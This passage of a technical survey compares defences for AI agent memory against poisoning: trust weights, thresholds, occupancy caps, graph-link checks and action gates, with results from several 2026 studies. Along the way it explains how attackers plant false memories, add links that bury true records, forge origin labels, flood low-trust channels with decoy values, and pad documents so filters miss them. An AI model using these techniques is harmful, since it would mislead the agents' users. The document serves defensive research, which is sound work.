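keep m if τ(m) ≥ θ, then rank what remains

With the trust weights of 0.7 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, the assistant drops both web pages before it ranks anything. It should drop the hotel page but keep the metro page. Similarity doesn't affect this decision, so the attacker gains nothing by imitating the user's question. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), such a threshold kept the attack success rate at zero for every number of poisoned entries tested, from two to fifteen. This result follows directly from the labels, because none of the poisoned entries had enough trust to pass the threshold. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) notes a drawback: refusing an entry because of its source also blocks its legitimate uses.

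A threshold is stricter than even a very heavy trust weight. When the store holds nothing trusted on a subject, and few trusted memories of any kind, ranking by the sum or product of trust and relevance will still return an untrusted memory, while a threshold will return nothing.

This strictness suits rules that should have no exceptions, such as who may read a private record. Wang and colleagues therefore check permission first and apply trust weights only to the records that pass. If a lack of permission only lowered the score, a private record that matched the query closely enough could still rank first. When they removed the permission check, their agents' task success rose from 95.0% to 96.0% because the private records were useful. But every observed attempt to read a forbidden record also succeeded, which the task success rate does not measure.

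An occupancy cap limits the number of low-trust memories instead of changing their scores. If the cap is c, the rule is:

1. Sort the candidates by similarity.
2. Take them in order until k places are full.
3. Once c low-trust memories are in, skip any others.

Karunanidhi proposes such a cap because no similarity score can override it and it still leaves room for untrusted evidence, but has not built one. With k at 5 and c at 1, the strike notice is retrieved. The planted hotel budget is too, but it can take only one place, and the user's remark gets another if it is among the four best trusted memories. The model then receives both €150 and €400 and has to choose between them, because the cap doesn't settle the conflict. The cap also offers no useful compromise when k is 1, since c must then be either 0, which bans untrusted memories, or 1, which gives no protection.

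Low-trust memories also compete with each other for the places under the cap. A planted claim that the metro is running normally, with a similarity of 0.96, would push out the genuine strike notice.

### When memories are linked

So far, the system has ranked each memory separately. Some systems also store links between memories, such as from a fact to the conversation it came from, and use those links in retrieval. Weighting each candidate memory separately can then miss the attack.

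The simpler problem is that a link can bring in a memory that was never ranked. Yang and colleagues traced one such case in Memora, which retrieved 12 facts and then added seven conversations linked to them. The planted text was in one of the added conversations and not in the original results, so a trust weight applied only to those results would have had no effect on it. The system could fix this by checking labels again after following the links.

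In *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case, in which the attacker adds only a link and no text. They worked mainly with HippoRAG2, which ranks memories by Personalized PageRank. This method models a walker who starts at the entries that match the request, follows links at random, and keeps jumping back to the start. A memory's score is the share of time the walker spends there. The shares add up to 1, so a new link that sends the walker towards one memory takes time away from others.

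Suppose the travel assistant's store also contains a genuine record that the user's previous employer paid €400 a night. An attacker could add links that draw the walker to this record and away from the current limit. The model would then receive the wrong memory, even though it is genuine and came from a trusted channel. Weighting or filtering the retrieved memories can't correct this, because they all have good labels and the current limit may not be among them. The relevant label is on the link, which never appears in the context.

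Fei and colleagues tested this on an agent that made transfers in a sandboxed ledger. Planted links misdirected 28 of 499 transfers. A defence that checked the provenance of the retrieved records allowed all 28, exactly as if there had been no defence. Their own method, AuthSelect, prevented all of them:

1. It runs the normal search and gets the agent's answer.
2. It removes every link written by an unauthenticated channel, whichever memories the link connects.
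3. It runs the same search again and gets a second answer.
4. If the answers agree, it accepts the result. If they differ, it uses the second answer or, for a more sensitive action, can ask for confirmation.

The extra search added 2–3% to the response time. The strongest attacker in these tests knew the correct answer and chose links to hide it, but this knowledge gave only a small advantage. On one set of questions, this attacker caused wrong answers in 4.8% of cases that the agent otherwise got right, compared with 4.0% for an attacker who didn't know the answers.

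A linked memory has this weakness only if links can change which memories get into the top k, as they can with Personalized PageRank. One search method in Graphiti chooses its candidates by their text and uses links only to reorder them, and planted links did not displace the right memory in any of 28 trials. The attacker must also be able to write links, as another agent or a data-import tool often can. Attackers who could only add text to HippoRAG2 never managed a hidden attack, because any text strong enough to change the selection was itself retrieved, so a check on its label could catch it.

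Removing all unauthenticated links can make an agent fail in harmless cases that depend on them. In a small test with nine such cases, the agent failed every one. Fei and colleagues avoided these failures by allowing unauthenticated links for low-risk answers and requiring authenticated ones for sensitive actions.

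## Does lowering the rank of low-trust memories reduce their influence?

Dash and colleagues recommend that agents record where each memory came from, so that retrieval can demote or quarantine the untrusted ones. The language model never reads a quarantined memory, but it may still read a demoted one, lower down the list. In four studies from 2026, researchers attacked memory systems that score entries by their provenance. Most of the defences reduced the damage, but it takes a close reading to see whether demotion or something stricter was responsible.

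### Who attached the labels

In all four studies, the experimenters chose which channel the false text arrived on. They had little alternative, because standard benchmarks don't record the channel each text came from. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran a provenance check over LoCoMo, a widely used collection of long conversations, and the check never blocked anything. LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from, so the check treated every turn as the user's.

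When experimenters add the labels themselves, they can easily build a test that the defence can't fail. If they label every planted memory untrusted and nothing else, the label alone identifies the planted memories. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) ran into this problem in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* when they tested a trust score for document sources. The source label perfectly identified the poisoned documents, so they don't count the score's performance as a detection result. For each of the four studies, it is unclear whether the defence would still work if some harmless text carried the same label.

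### Demotion that leaves the false text in view

With trust weighting switched off, Karunanidhi's attack planted three false exchanges for each of 120 questions and cut accuracy from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi then repeated the test with Aegis's released weights and with the heavier ones. The false exchanges were labeled untrusted, the genuine conversation was labeled internal, and the agent retrieved 15 memories per question.

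| Set-up | Correct answers, out of 120 | Questions with a false memory ranked first | Share of the context that was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 102 (85.0%) | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust weight | 36 (30.0%) | 100% | 20.0% |
| Attack, released weights | 38 (31.7%) | 87% | 20.0% |
| Attack, heavier weights | 57 (47.5%) | 2% | 8.8% |

The released weights moved the false memories out of first place for 13% of the questions. But all three false exchanges were still in the context every time, filling three of its fifteen places (20%), and the agent got only two more questions right. To see whether chance could explain the gain, Karunanidhi used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one set-up got right and the other got wrong. If the set-ups were equally good, those questions should split about evenly between them. The p-value was 0.80, so chance alone would often produce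 a split at least this uneven. Random variation can be larger than this. In Bhowmik's experiments, switching on the provenance check that never blocked anything changed accuracy on one conversation by nine points.

The heavier weights helped (p = 0.0015), but they recovered only 21 of the 66 questions lost to the attack. A false memory now ranked first for just 2% of questions, so false memories in first place can't explain the remaining errors. Those errors probably occurred because the context still held about 1.3 false exchanges per question. The model reads the whole context, so a false statement in ninth place can still mislead it.

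The heavier weights didn't exclude every false memory. For some questions, fewer than fifteen trusted memories scored high enough to keep the false ones out.

In this first test, only the false memories were untrusted, so the label alone identified them. To fix this, Karunanidhi built a second corpus and also labelled as untrusted a random 20% of the exchanges that didn't contain the answer, which made about 94% of the untrusted text harmless. The heavier weights worked even better on this corpus, raising accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%, and no false memory ranked first for any question.

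Karunanidhi warns that 70.0% is an upper bound. The relabelled exchanges all came from the part of the conversation that didn't contain the answer, so the weights removed distractions along with the falsehoods. Distractions hurt this agent even without an attack. Its accuracy on questions that draw on several sessions fell from 74% to 61% when it retrieved 50 memories instead of 15. In a real store, some of the untrusted text would be useful, and the agent would answer fewer questions correctly without it.

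Before weighting, the harmless untrusted text filled only 6.6% of the context, or about one place in fifteen. Freeing one place seems too little to explain all of the difference between 57 correct answers in the first corpus and 84 in the second. The second corpus also had fewer trusted memories to compete with the false ones, which should have made the false ones slightly harder to exclude.

Aegis's content screen refused none of the 360 false exchanges. Counting only refusals could miss some detections, because Quantify Labs' documentation lists flagging, not rejection, as the default response to a suspected injection. But Karunanidhi says the false exchanges were not flagged either. The screen did refuse 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges, mostly because they seemed to contain passwords or keys.

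These results come from one embedding model, one answering model and an attacker who wrote each falsehood once and never revised it. An attacker who kept revising the false memories could make them more similar to the queries and get more of them retrieved despite the heavier weights.

### Counting low-trust reports as evidence

Nous, the system that Singh tested, settles conflicts between reports using probabilities rather than rank. Each report shifts the probabilities of the possible values by an amount that depends on its trust, so a low-trust false report can be in the store and have almost no influence.

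Whether lowering their rank helps depends on how trust is assigned. Singh's system, Nous, first inferred trust from wording, which worked well when confident speakers were usually right. In scenarios where the true value was hedged and the false one was stated firmly, Nous got every answer wrong, while keeping the latest value got 42% right. An attacker can create this situation deliberately. False claims worded like "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified" earned an average trust of 0.96. Because Singh wrote both the claims and the scorer, this result shows that such a score can be forged, but not that any particular product would fail.

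Singh then capped each report's trust at the trust level of its channel. In a simulation, four trusted reports established a true value, and an attacker sent up to 50 false reports through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The table gives the attack success rate over 400 trials for each combination.

| How the memory settles conflicts | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
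| Keeps the most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighs reports by their wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighs reports by wording, capped by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the attacker's channel the same trust as the others, success returned to 100%. The label was therefore essential, and the update rule shows why. Suppose a fact has n candidate values and a report with trust r supports one of them. Nous treats the report as having probability r if that value is true, and spreads the remaining 1 − r evenly over the other n − 1 values. The report therefore multiplies the odds of its own value against any other by

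r ÷ [(1 − r) / (n − 1)] = r(n − 1) / (1 − r)

The report supports the value it states only if this factor is above 1, which means r(n − 1) > 1 − r, or r > 1/n. With one true and one false candidate, n is 2, so r must be above 0.5.

At a trust of 0.2, each false report divides the odds of the false value by four, so the 50 false reports raised the probability Nous assigned to the true value. The zeros in the table follow from this arithmetic, so more trials couldn't have changed them.

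If the attacker's channel has a trust above 0.5, a large enough flood of reports will always outweigh the honest ones. The four honest reports, with a trust of 0.9 each, would put the odds at 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favour of the truth. An attacker whose channel had a trust of 0.55 would need 44 reports to overturn that, and one at 0.51 would need 220. Singh found that protection failed above about 0.55, but the largest flood in the table was 50 reports. A bigger flood would probably have brought the failure point closer to 0.5.

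The break-even point also falls as the number of candidates grows. With three candidates it is 1/3, and with six it is about 0.17, so even reports from a channel with a trust of 0.2 would start to help the attacker. Nous adds a new candidate whenever a report mentions one, so under the published formula an attacker could lower the break-even point by inventing a few decoy values before sending the flood. Singh's simulation uses one false value, so it doesn't test this.

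True reports from a channel below the break-even point also count as evidence against what they say. If the travel assistant used this rule with two candidates and a web trust of 0.2, a genuine notice of a metro strike would quadruple its odds that the trains were running. A designer could avoid this by treating every low-trust report as weak evidence for its claim, but then an attacker could again succeed by flooding the channel, because the rule treats 50 reports from one attacker as independent. Setting the trust to exactly 0.5 avoids both problems in the two-candidate case, but the assistant then ignores the channel completely.

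Singh also tried the attack on a small coding assistant. A false web claim that the project had moved to MongoDB always fooled a version that stored and retrieved plain text, but never fooled Nous. The assistant worked on a single code repository, and in both tests Singh assigned the channel trust correctly by hand. The update rule also helps only when memories conflict. On part of LoCoMo, where people seldom contradict each other, replacing it with "keep the latest value" didn't reduce accuracy.

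### Re-ranking with and without an action gate

MAP-Graph, the shared memory built by Wang and colleagues, both re-ranks records and checks them again before the agents act. It multiplies each record's similarity by a path trust, which depends on the record's whole history:

path trust = S × I × F × P × V × A, limited to the range from 0 to 1

- **S, source trust:** the lowest trust among the record's original sources, or 0.80 if it has none on file.
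- **I, integrity:** 1 for a clean history, multiplied by 0.25 for an untrusted or poisoned ancestor, by 0.45 for a private one and by 0.15 for a revoked one. Each penalty applies once, and they compound.
- **F, transformation:** 1 minus 0.08 for a message from an agent, 0.10 for a summary and 0.03 for each later rewriting, but never below 0.35.
- **P, permission:** 1 if the agent may read the record, otherwise 0.
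- **V, verification:** 1 plus 0.05 for each highly trusted ancestor, up to 1.20.
- **A, writer reliability:** 0.95 by default.

Suppose another agent summarises the travel site's page with the false €400 hotel budget, and the site has a source trust of 0.4. The summary's path trust is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.87 × 1 × 1 × 0.95, or about 0.08. The user's own remark, with a source trust of 0.9 and no penalties, has a path trust of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Multiplying by the similarities of 0.82 and 0.50 gives final scores of 0.07 and 0.43, so the true limit ranks well above the false one.

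The second check is an action gate, which examines the memories that support an action just before the agent takes it. If any of those memories has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor, the gate blocks a high-risk action. If the action is less risky, the gate may block it, remove the sensitive material or ask for verification. The gate also requires the most trusted supporting memory to have a trust score of at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for a low- or medium-risk action and 0.85 for a high-risk one.

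Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic office, software and research tasks. In each task, four agents took turns and the last one proposed an action, which the test only simulated. They measured the attack success rate on the 450 tasks with poisoned memories and the rate of unsafe actions on all 2,700. They then removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Attack success rate | Unsafe actions |
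|---|---|---|
| Full MAP-Graph | 0% | 1.52% |
| Without trust propagation and re-ranking | 0% | 8.56% |
| Without the rules about ancestors | 32.89% | 25.41% |
| Without the action gate | 34.89% | 27.00% |
| Without any provenance features | 29.33% | 27.89% |
| Ordinary shared memory | 30.89% | 28.37% |
| No stored memory | 33.56% | 28.81% |

Removing trust propagation and re-ranking added about 190 unsafe actions, but none came from poisoned memories. The rates for private and revoked memories also stayed at zero, so all 231 unsafe actions must have come from the 450 tasks about judging an action's risk. Losing re-ranking may not have caused the increase, because removing trust propagation also weakened the gate, which uses path trust for its thresholds.

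Removing the gate while leaving re-ranking on is a more informative test. The attack still succeeded in 157 of the 450 poisoned tasks, which is no better than ordinary shared memory with no provenance features. One likely reason is that each task's store may hold so few records that a demoted one still gets a place in the context.

The threshold alone didn't help much either. When Wang and colleagues kept it but removed the rules about ancestors, the attack succeeded almost as often as with no gate. The gate applies the threshold only to the most trusted supporting memory, so one clean record beside a poisoned one may be enough to pass. On its own, a record with a poisoned ancestor would normally fail, because it can't score above 0.25 × 1.20 × 0.95 = 0.285, which is below even the threshold for an answer.

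Agents with no memory store failed on the poisoned tasks about as often as agents with an ordinary one. They still saw source documents and each other's messages, so the attack could succeed without the store. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of retrieval and a better test of whether anything blocks the final action.

The results also depended heavily on the language model. The ablations all used Qwen2.5-7B. On a subset of 540 tasks, ordinary shared memory led to unsafe actions in 29.07% of tasks with that model, but only 3.52% with GLM-4-9B and 6.11% with Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark also gave MAP-Graph labels identifying the poisoned sources. A real system would have labels only for whether a source was untrusted, so it would also have to block actions based on harmless untrusted text.

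### Refusing entries from other agents

*Forget to Improve* describes CURATOR, a memory system for small devices such as robots, which learn by storing lessons from past tasks and sharing them. CURATOR gives each entry m a score:

score(m) = (value(m) − λ · harm(m)) / size(m)

The value is an estimate of how much the entry will help with future tasks, and the size is in bytes. The harm combines the risk that an old lesson misleads the agent on a new task with a provenance term. λ sets how heavily harm counts. CURATOR uses the score to choose which entries to keep, which to send to other agents and which to accept from them.

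The cross-agent test used two robot-arm controllers and a more powerful hub on a real wireless network. When the hub sent everything and the receiving agent accepted it, the attack succeeded 66% of the time. With the provenance term, the success rate was about 3%. Without the term, it was 64% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 62% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Each average covers only five runs, but the difference is far larger than the variation between runs.

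The single-agent test had a similar result. The attack success rate was 75% without a defence, zero with the full score and 75% with the provenance term removed, while task accuracy barely changed (60.5% with the term and 60.4% without). The attack success rate also stayed at 75% when the memory was cut to the same small size by discarding the oldest entries, so the smaller size did not explain the drop to zero.

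*Forget to Improve* calls the zero "structural rather than statistical" because entries could reach the store only through the admission check, which scored every planted entry below its threshold. The result shows that the check rejected these entries, but not how often it would reject others.

It's also unclear how much of this recognition came from the channel. The provenance term combines an entry's origin with how often the entry has reinforced itself across sessions and how closely it resembles an injected instruction. Genuine lessons from other agents have the same external origin as planted ones, so origin alone can't separate them. CURATOR accepts the genuine lessons because they score low on the other two signals. A plain falsehood such as Karunanidhi's wrong playlist count contains no instruction, so CURATOR might well accept it too.

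The origin label provides some of the protection. When attackers forged it to make entries look like the agent's own, their success rate rose from zero to 30% with fifteen planted entries. That is still well below the 75% that four entries achieved against an undefended memory, presumably because the other signals kept working.

The extra signals may also explain why CURATOR has a range of settings that stops attacks without reducing accuracy, while Aegis doesn't. Attack success against CURATOR fell from 79% with λ at 0 to zero once λ reached 1, and accuracy didn't decline until λ passed 4. Aegis always gives harmless and planted text from the same channel the same penalty.

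### Which results come from ranking?

Only Karunanidhi's test of the released weights changed the order of the false memories while leaving all of them in the context, and it found no measurable benefit. MAP-Graph without its gate also suggests that reordering does not help, although its benchmark is less suited to the question. In the full MAP-Graph, the gate stopped the poisoned actions. The heavier Aegis weights helped by pushing false memories out of the context, not by lowering their rank within it. CURATOR excludes entries before they reach the store. Nous reduces the influence of false reports without removing them, but it does so through its rule for weighing evidence, not through rank.

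A good ranking doesn't guarantee that harmful entries are excluded, because exclusion depends on where the cutoff falls. Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical documents with shuffled filler words until they were as long as ordinary ones. Their content-based scorer still rated a poisoned document as more suspicious than a clean one about 95% of the time. But at the threshold they had chosen, it missed 98.6% of the padded documents, and the share of poisoned documents reaching the model's context rose from zero to 94%. Trust-weighted retrieval has the same weakness, since a false memory that drops from first to eleventh place is still read if the cutoff is at fifteen.

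None of the four studies measured the effect of rank directly by giving the model the same memories and changing only their order.

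## What is lost when a low-trust channel carries the truth?

A travel assistant gets much of the information it needs from sources other than its user. The strike notice comes from a website, a change of departure time from an airline's e-mail, and the company's spending limit from the expenses agent. Aegis would label all three untrusted.

Some products already keep material from low-trust channels out of long-term memory. After a web result, OpenClaw marks everything the agent writes for the rest of that turn as untrusted for memory. Suppose a user asks about the Lisbon metro, and the agent looks it up and correctly tells her about Friday's strike. That answer counts as untrusted even though the agent wrote it. When OpenClaw later condenses its sessions into lasting memories, it drops untrusted candidates before the model sees them. This keeps out planted text, but it also discards the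 correct strike warning.

### When all the evidence is untrusted

Karunanidhi built a third corpus to measure this loss. It used the same 120 LongMemEval questions as the poisoning tests but contained no false memories. Karunanidhi labelled as untrusted the exchanges that held the answers, then ran the questions without trust weighting and again with the heavier weights.

| | No trust weight | Heavier weights |
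|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 120 | 103 (85.8%) | 5 (4.2%) |
| Evidence recall | 99.17% | 0% |
| Share of the context that was untrusted | 50.67% | 0% |

Evidence recall is the share of questions for which the agent retrieved the memories holding the answer. With the heavier weights, it was zero. The two runs differed on 98 questions, and on every one the heavier weights turned a right answer into a wrong one or an abstention. Karunanidhi predicted this before the run from the heavier weights' margin of 0.544.

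The agent rarely made anything up. It abstained in 96.2% of its answers, according to Karunanidhi. (No whole number of answers out of 120 gives 96.2%, so the figure may cover only some of them.)

This is a deliberately constructed worst case, since few real agents would get every answer from an untrusted channel. Karunanidhi estimates that losses grow in proportion to the share of evidence affected, so an agent with 10% of its evidence on untrusted channels would lose about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. If f is the share of questions whose evidence is untrusted, the two measured points give

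accuracy ≈ 85.8% − 81.7% × f

At f = 0.1, accuracy would be about 77.6%.

The estimate works if each answer is in one memory. A question that needs three memories can fail when any one of them is missing. If each memory independently has a 10% chance of being untrusted, the chance of losing at least one of the three is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. More than a quarter of LongMemEval's questions draw on several sessions. Losses would be smaller if the store had so few trusted memories that untrusted ones were still retrieved, or if a trusted channel repeated the same fact.

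Another defence provides some evidence that success on legitimate tasks falls roughly in proportion to the amount of provenance data missing. Xu and colleagues built a firewall that treats a memory as unauthorised if its provenance is missing. When they removed 20% of the provenance data, they saw no unauthorised actions, but the success rate on legitimate tasks dropped to 81.4%, compared with 100% in their web tests with complete provenance.

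An agent can lose access to true information even when nobody attacks it. If a company moves its expenses policy from an internal database to an outside web service, the policy may become untrusted, and the agent will stop finding it. Karunanidhi points out that anyone able to route genuine information through an untrusted channel can also make it unretrievable on purpose, using the defence for denial of service.

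### When the truth is a correction

An agent abstains only if nothing else in its memory looks like an answer. Suppose the user said in May that her flight leaves at 10:40, and the airline e-mails in June that it now leaves at 9:55. An agent that suppresses the e-mail will answer 10:40 rather than say it doesn't know, and she may miss her flight.

Singh tested corrections like this one in Nous, the memory that weighs conflicting reports by trust. In synthetic scenarios, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when the true correction arrived on a channel with a trust of 0.3. Accuracy was 21% in the noisiest setting and 88% where conflicts were sparse. In the small coding assistant, Nous also got a genuine low-trust correction wrong, while the version that only stored and retrieved text got it right.

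At least part of the loss comes from Nous's update rule, which treats a report from a channel below the break-even trust as evidence against what the report states. If the assistant is deciding between two times, each further e-mail from the airline would make it more confident in the wrong one.

Changing the cap on that channel's trust can't fix this, because the rule treats every low-trust report that contradicts an established value the same way, whether or not the report is true. If a cap makes Nous ignore a false claim about MongoDB, it also makes Nous ignore a true one.

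### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Most of an agent's traffic is harmless, so even a small error rate on that traffic could matter more than a rare attack. Bhowmik measured four memory defences on ordinary conversation with no attacker. The tests used the first 150 turns of five LoCoMo conversations, 255 questions, and three runs of each set-up. The same model answered the questions and ran the two defences that needed a model.

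| Defence | What it blocked | Change in accuracy, in points | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for injection phrases | Nothing | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance check | Nothing | +0.8 | 0% |
| Model that screens each turn before storage | 0.4% of turns | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Model that judges each retrieved memory | 2.2% of memories judged | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four together | 0.4% of turns and 1.3% of memories judged | +4.7 | 4.5% |

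No defence detectably reduced accuracy, but the 95% intervals ranged from ±2.4 to ±4.6 points, so a loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gain as a benefit because blocking a turn changes what the system extracts from later turns, so the accuracies with and without blocking come from different memory stores.

These reassuring numbers don't cover channel weighting, because the provenance check had no channel labels. LoCoMo's conversations have two speakers. If only one of them had counted as the user, the check would have blocked about half of each conversation, and accuracy would probably have been very different.

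The check on retrieved memories is more informative because it shows how much evidence a defence can withhold without visibly affecting accuracy. The check withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An annotator who couldn't see the answers reviewed 50 of the dropped memories, and Bhowmik decided four unclear cases. The content justified dropping only two of the 50. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but only three of those 26 drops coincided with a correct answer becoming wrong. The model judged each memory without seeing the question or the conversation the memory came from, and judged it again each time the search returned it. It dropped each distrusted memory 2.4 times on average.

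An earlier version of the study reported that this check lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from answering with a different model than the baseline used, and the remaining 1.5 were too few to distinguish from chance.

A quarantine based on source labels also seemed to reduce accuracy very little in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (Zang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They tested 11 language models with several ways of managing stored memories, including a quarantine that hides every record from an untrusted source. Without an attack, accuracy varied by only 3–5% across the methods. The quarantine cut the success of attacks through tools to nearly zero, but it did much less against attacks through user interactions. However, the helpful memories came from a separate, benign interaction that Zang and colleagues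 don't appear to have marked untrusted. If they didn't, the quarantine had no true memories to hide, and the test couldn't have shown the loss that Karunanidhi found.

Filters that read the text can exclude the truth too. Kumar and Sahaym reran published filters for retrieved documents and measured the share of clean documents each one blocked. A perplexity test, which looks for text that a language model rates as improbable, blocked the fewest, at 0.3%, and a filter that looks for contradictions between documents blocked the most, at 42%. Of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed, 12 did not report this share for the recommended setting. In one web test by Xu and colleagues, a content filter blocked every legitimate task and still let 30% of the attacks through.

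### Would a cap lose less?

Karunanidhi argues for an occupancy cap, a limit on how many low-trust memories the agent retrieves, roughly as follows:

1. A good policy would prefer trusted evidence but never discard the only evidence there is.
2. A trust weight can't promise this, because it applies the same penalty to every untrusted memory and nothing limits how many it excludes.
3. Under a cap of c, false memories can fill at most c places, however closely they match the question.
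4. True memories from the same channel can compete for those c places without a penalty, so the system doesn't shut them out automatically.

The third step is sound if the labels are right, but the fourth needs more care. Karunanidhi describes the cap as reserving space for untrusted evidence, and the paper's conclusion includes the phrase "a floor and a ceiling", but a cap only sets a maximum. With only a ceiling, ten better-matching trusted memories would still take all ten places. A floor would prevent that, but it would also guarantee places to an attacker whenever the only untrusted text on a subject was false.

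To see where the cap helps, suppose k is 10 and the cap is 3. The store holds plenty of trusted memories about the trip, but also five untrusted memories that match the question better than any trusted one. The table compares the cap with ranking by similarity alone and with a weight heavy enough to exclude untrusted text.

| What the five untrusted memories are | Similarity alone | Heavy weight | Cap of 3 |
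|---|---|---|---|
| All true, and the only evidence | 5 true, 5 trusted | 10 trusted, no answer | 3 true, 7 trusted |
| All false, with the truth on a trusted channel | 5 false, 5 trusted | 10 trusted | 3 false, 7 trusted |
| Three false ones that match best, then two true ones, which are the only evidence | 3 false, 2 true, 5 trusted | 10 trusted, no answer | 3 false, 7 trusted, no true evidence |

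In the first row, the cap keeps the strike notice that a heavy weight would drop. The cap still drops two true memories, which matters if the user asked for the cheapest of five hotel quotes, each from a different website. In Karunanidhi's corpus of untrusted evidence, about half of the undefended context was untrusted. That would be about five places in ten, so a cap of 3 would often have removed something there too.

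The heavy weight does best in the second row. The cap removes two of the five false memories, but the other three still reach the model. Two additional trusted memories take the open places, and these might include the true hotel budget.

The cap performs worst in the third row, where it does more harm than no defence, because ranking by similarity alone would at least give the model both the true and the false memories. In general, if m false memories match better than the true one, the true one is included only when m is less than c. An attacker who wants to hide a true memory from an untrusted channel therefore needs to plant only three memories instead of ten. Raising the cap makes this harder but lets in more false text.

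A designer could allow each website or sender only one of the low-trust places. Three planted pages on one site would then take only one place, leaving two for the true memories. This would fail against an attacker who could post on three sites.

Nobody appears to have published an implementation or a test of the cap between August and early December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from experiments by Zang and colleagues that directly controlled how often true and false records reached the model. The agent always received five records, and the true one was among them 80% of the time. When the experimenters raised how often a single false record was included from 20% to 100% of the time, the attack success rate rose from 13% to 63%.

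At the top of that range, every context held exactly one false record, the most a cap of 1 would allow. The true record was missing from 20% of the contexts. Even if the attack succeeded in all of those, it must also have succeeded in at least (63 − 20) / 80, or about 54%, of the contexts that held both records. This result comes from one model and one kind of attack, and a plain falsehood might persuade the model less often. But it suggests that limiting false text to one place in five can still leave a lot of damage.

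Karunanidhi's own attack planted three false exchanges per question, so a cap of 3 or more would have changed nothing. The heavier weights had already cut the average to about 1.3 false exchanges in 15 places, and accuracy was still only 47.5%. A cap of 1 would probably also leave the agent well below its unattacked accuracy.

Another way to keep untrusted evidence available is to ask before using it. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, object that barring all influence from untrusted memory would also bar legitimate tasks whose next step depends on something the agent recalled. They point to CaMeL, a defence that plans in isolation from untrusted data, which completed no tasks in one automated benchmark of dynamic tasks. Their own system works in four steps:

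1. The main model sees an untrusted memory only as a handle, a reference that it can pass around but can't read.
2. A second model with no tools searches the untrusted text and returns handles for whatever looks relevant.
3. To release the text, the system displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction to a person or a verifying model.
4. If the checker accepts, the main model may read the value or use it in a tool. If not, the memory stays in the store.

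The system would keep the strike notice but hold it back until the user approved it. She could also reject the planted hotel budget, because she knows her own limit. A false strike notice would be harder for her to recognise, since she has no better information than the assistant does. Jiang and colleagues state that approval means authorisation, not truth. They observed no successful attacks on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of dormant planted memories, but someone has to make all the approval decisions.

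### Which mistake costs more?

Karunanidhi calls excluding a true memory a failure of availability and admitting a false one a failure of integrity, and considers it defensible to trade one for the other. An assistant that says it doesn't know about Friday's metro at least lets the user know to look elsewhere, which a confident false answer doesn't do. This distinction doesn't hold for corrections, because leaving out the airline's e-mail also produces a confident false answer.

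The choice can be put as arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a memory is false, H the harm if the model reads it and it is false, and B the loss if the system excludes it and it is true. Excluding it is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as p > 1 / (1 + H/B). Kumar and Sahaym use a threshold of this form for documents. In Karunanidhi's mixed corpus, about 6% of the untrusted memories were planted, so excluding them all makes sense only if a false memory does about 16 times as much harm as losing a true one.

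That 6% describes the whole store, but attackers write text to match particular questions. Harmless untrusted text filled only 6.6% of the retrieved context in that corpus. If the three planted exchanges took three of the fifteen places, as they did in the first corpus, they filled 20%. The probability that a retrieved untrusted memory was false would then be 20 / 26.6, or about 75%, and exclusion would do more good than harm even if H were only a third of B. For a question that nobody has attacked, the probability is zero and exclusion can only do harm. Whether exclusion helps therefore depends heavily on how many questions an attacker targets, which a designer usually doesn't know.

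Karunanidhi's accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how many questions can depend on untrusted evidence before the heavier weights do more harm than good. Suppose an attacker targets 10% of questions, regardless of where their evidence came from, and the weights don't reduce accuracy when the evidence is trusted and nobody attacks. The weights raise accuracy by 17.5 points on attacked questions with trusted evidence, which adds at most 1.75 points to overall accuracy. They lower accuracy by about 75 points on questions with untrusted evidence. They therefore lower overall accuracy once more than about 2% of questions depend on untrusted evidence. If the attacker targeted every question, that threshold would be about 40%.

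This estimate counts an abstention and a false answer as equally bad, which is wrong for many tasks. Sending a payment to a planted account number is much worse than failing to find the right one. But if the user wants a restaurant near her hotel, a bad suggestion does little harm, and nearly all the useful information will come from strangers on the web. An agent may do both tasks with the same memories, and a fixed trust weight is the same for both. None of the document retrieval defences that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed set its threshold by how much harm a mistake would do.

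## Where do the weights come from, and can they be learned?

Most published trust weights are designers' judgements. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon describe theirs as assumptions about which health sources are credible, not as values learned from data. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, a defence for memories that several agents share, don't claim that their constants are the best ones. Such judgements may still be good, but a designer can't tell without some idea of what the right weights would be.

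### The log-odds rule

If the system only has to decide which of two conflicting claims is true, the weights can be calculated exactly. Suppose the travel assistant has to determine whether the Lisbon metro will run on Friday, and starts with no reason to favour either answer. Several sources each answer yes or no. Each source is right with a known probability p, and their errors are independent.

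As in Singh's memory system, Nous, each report of a strike multiplies the odds of a strike by p / (1 − p), the ratio of its probability if there is a strike to its probability if there isn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each source a weight of

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The assistant adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the one with the higher total. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that no other rule makes fewer mistakes under these assumptions.

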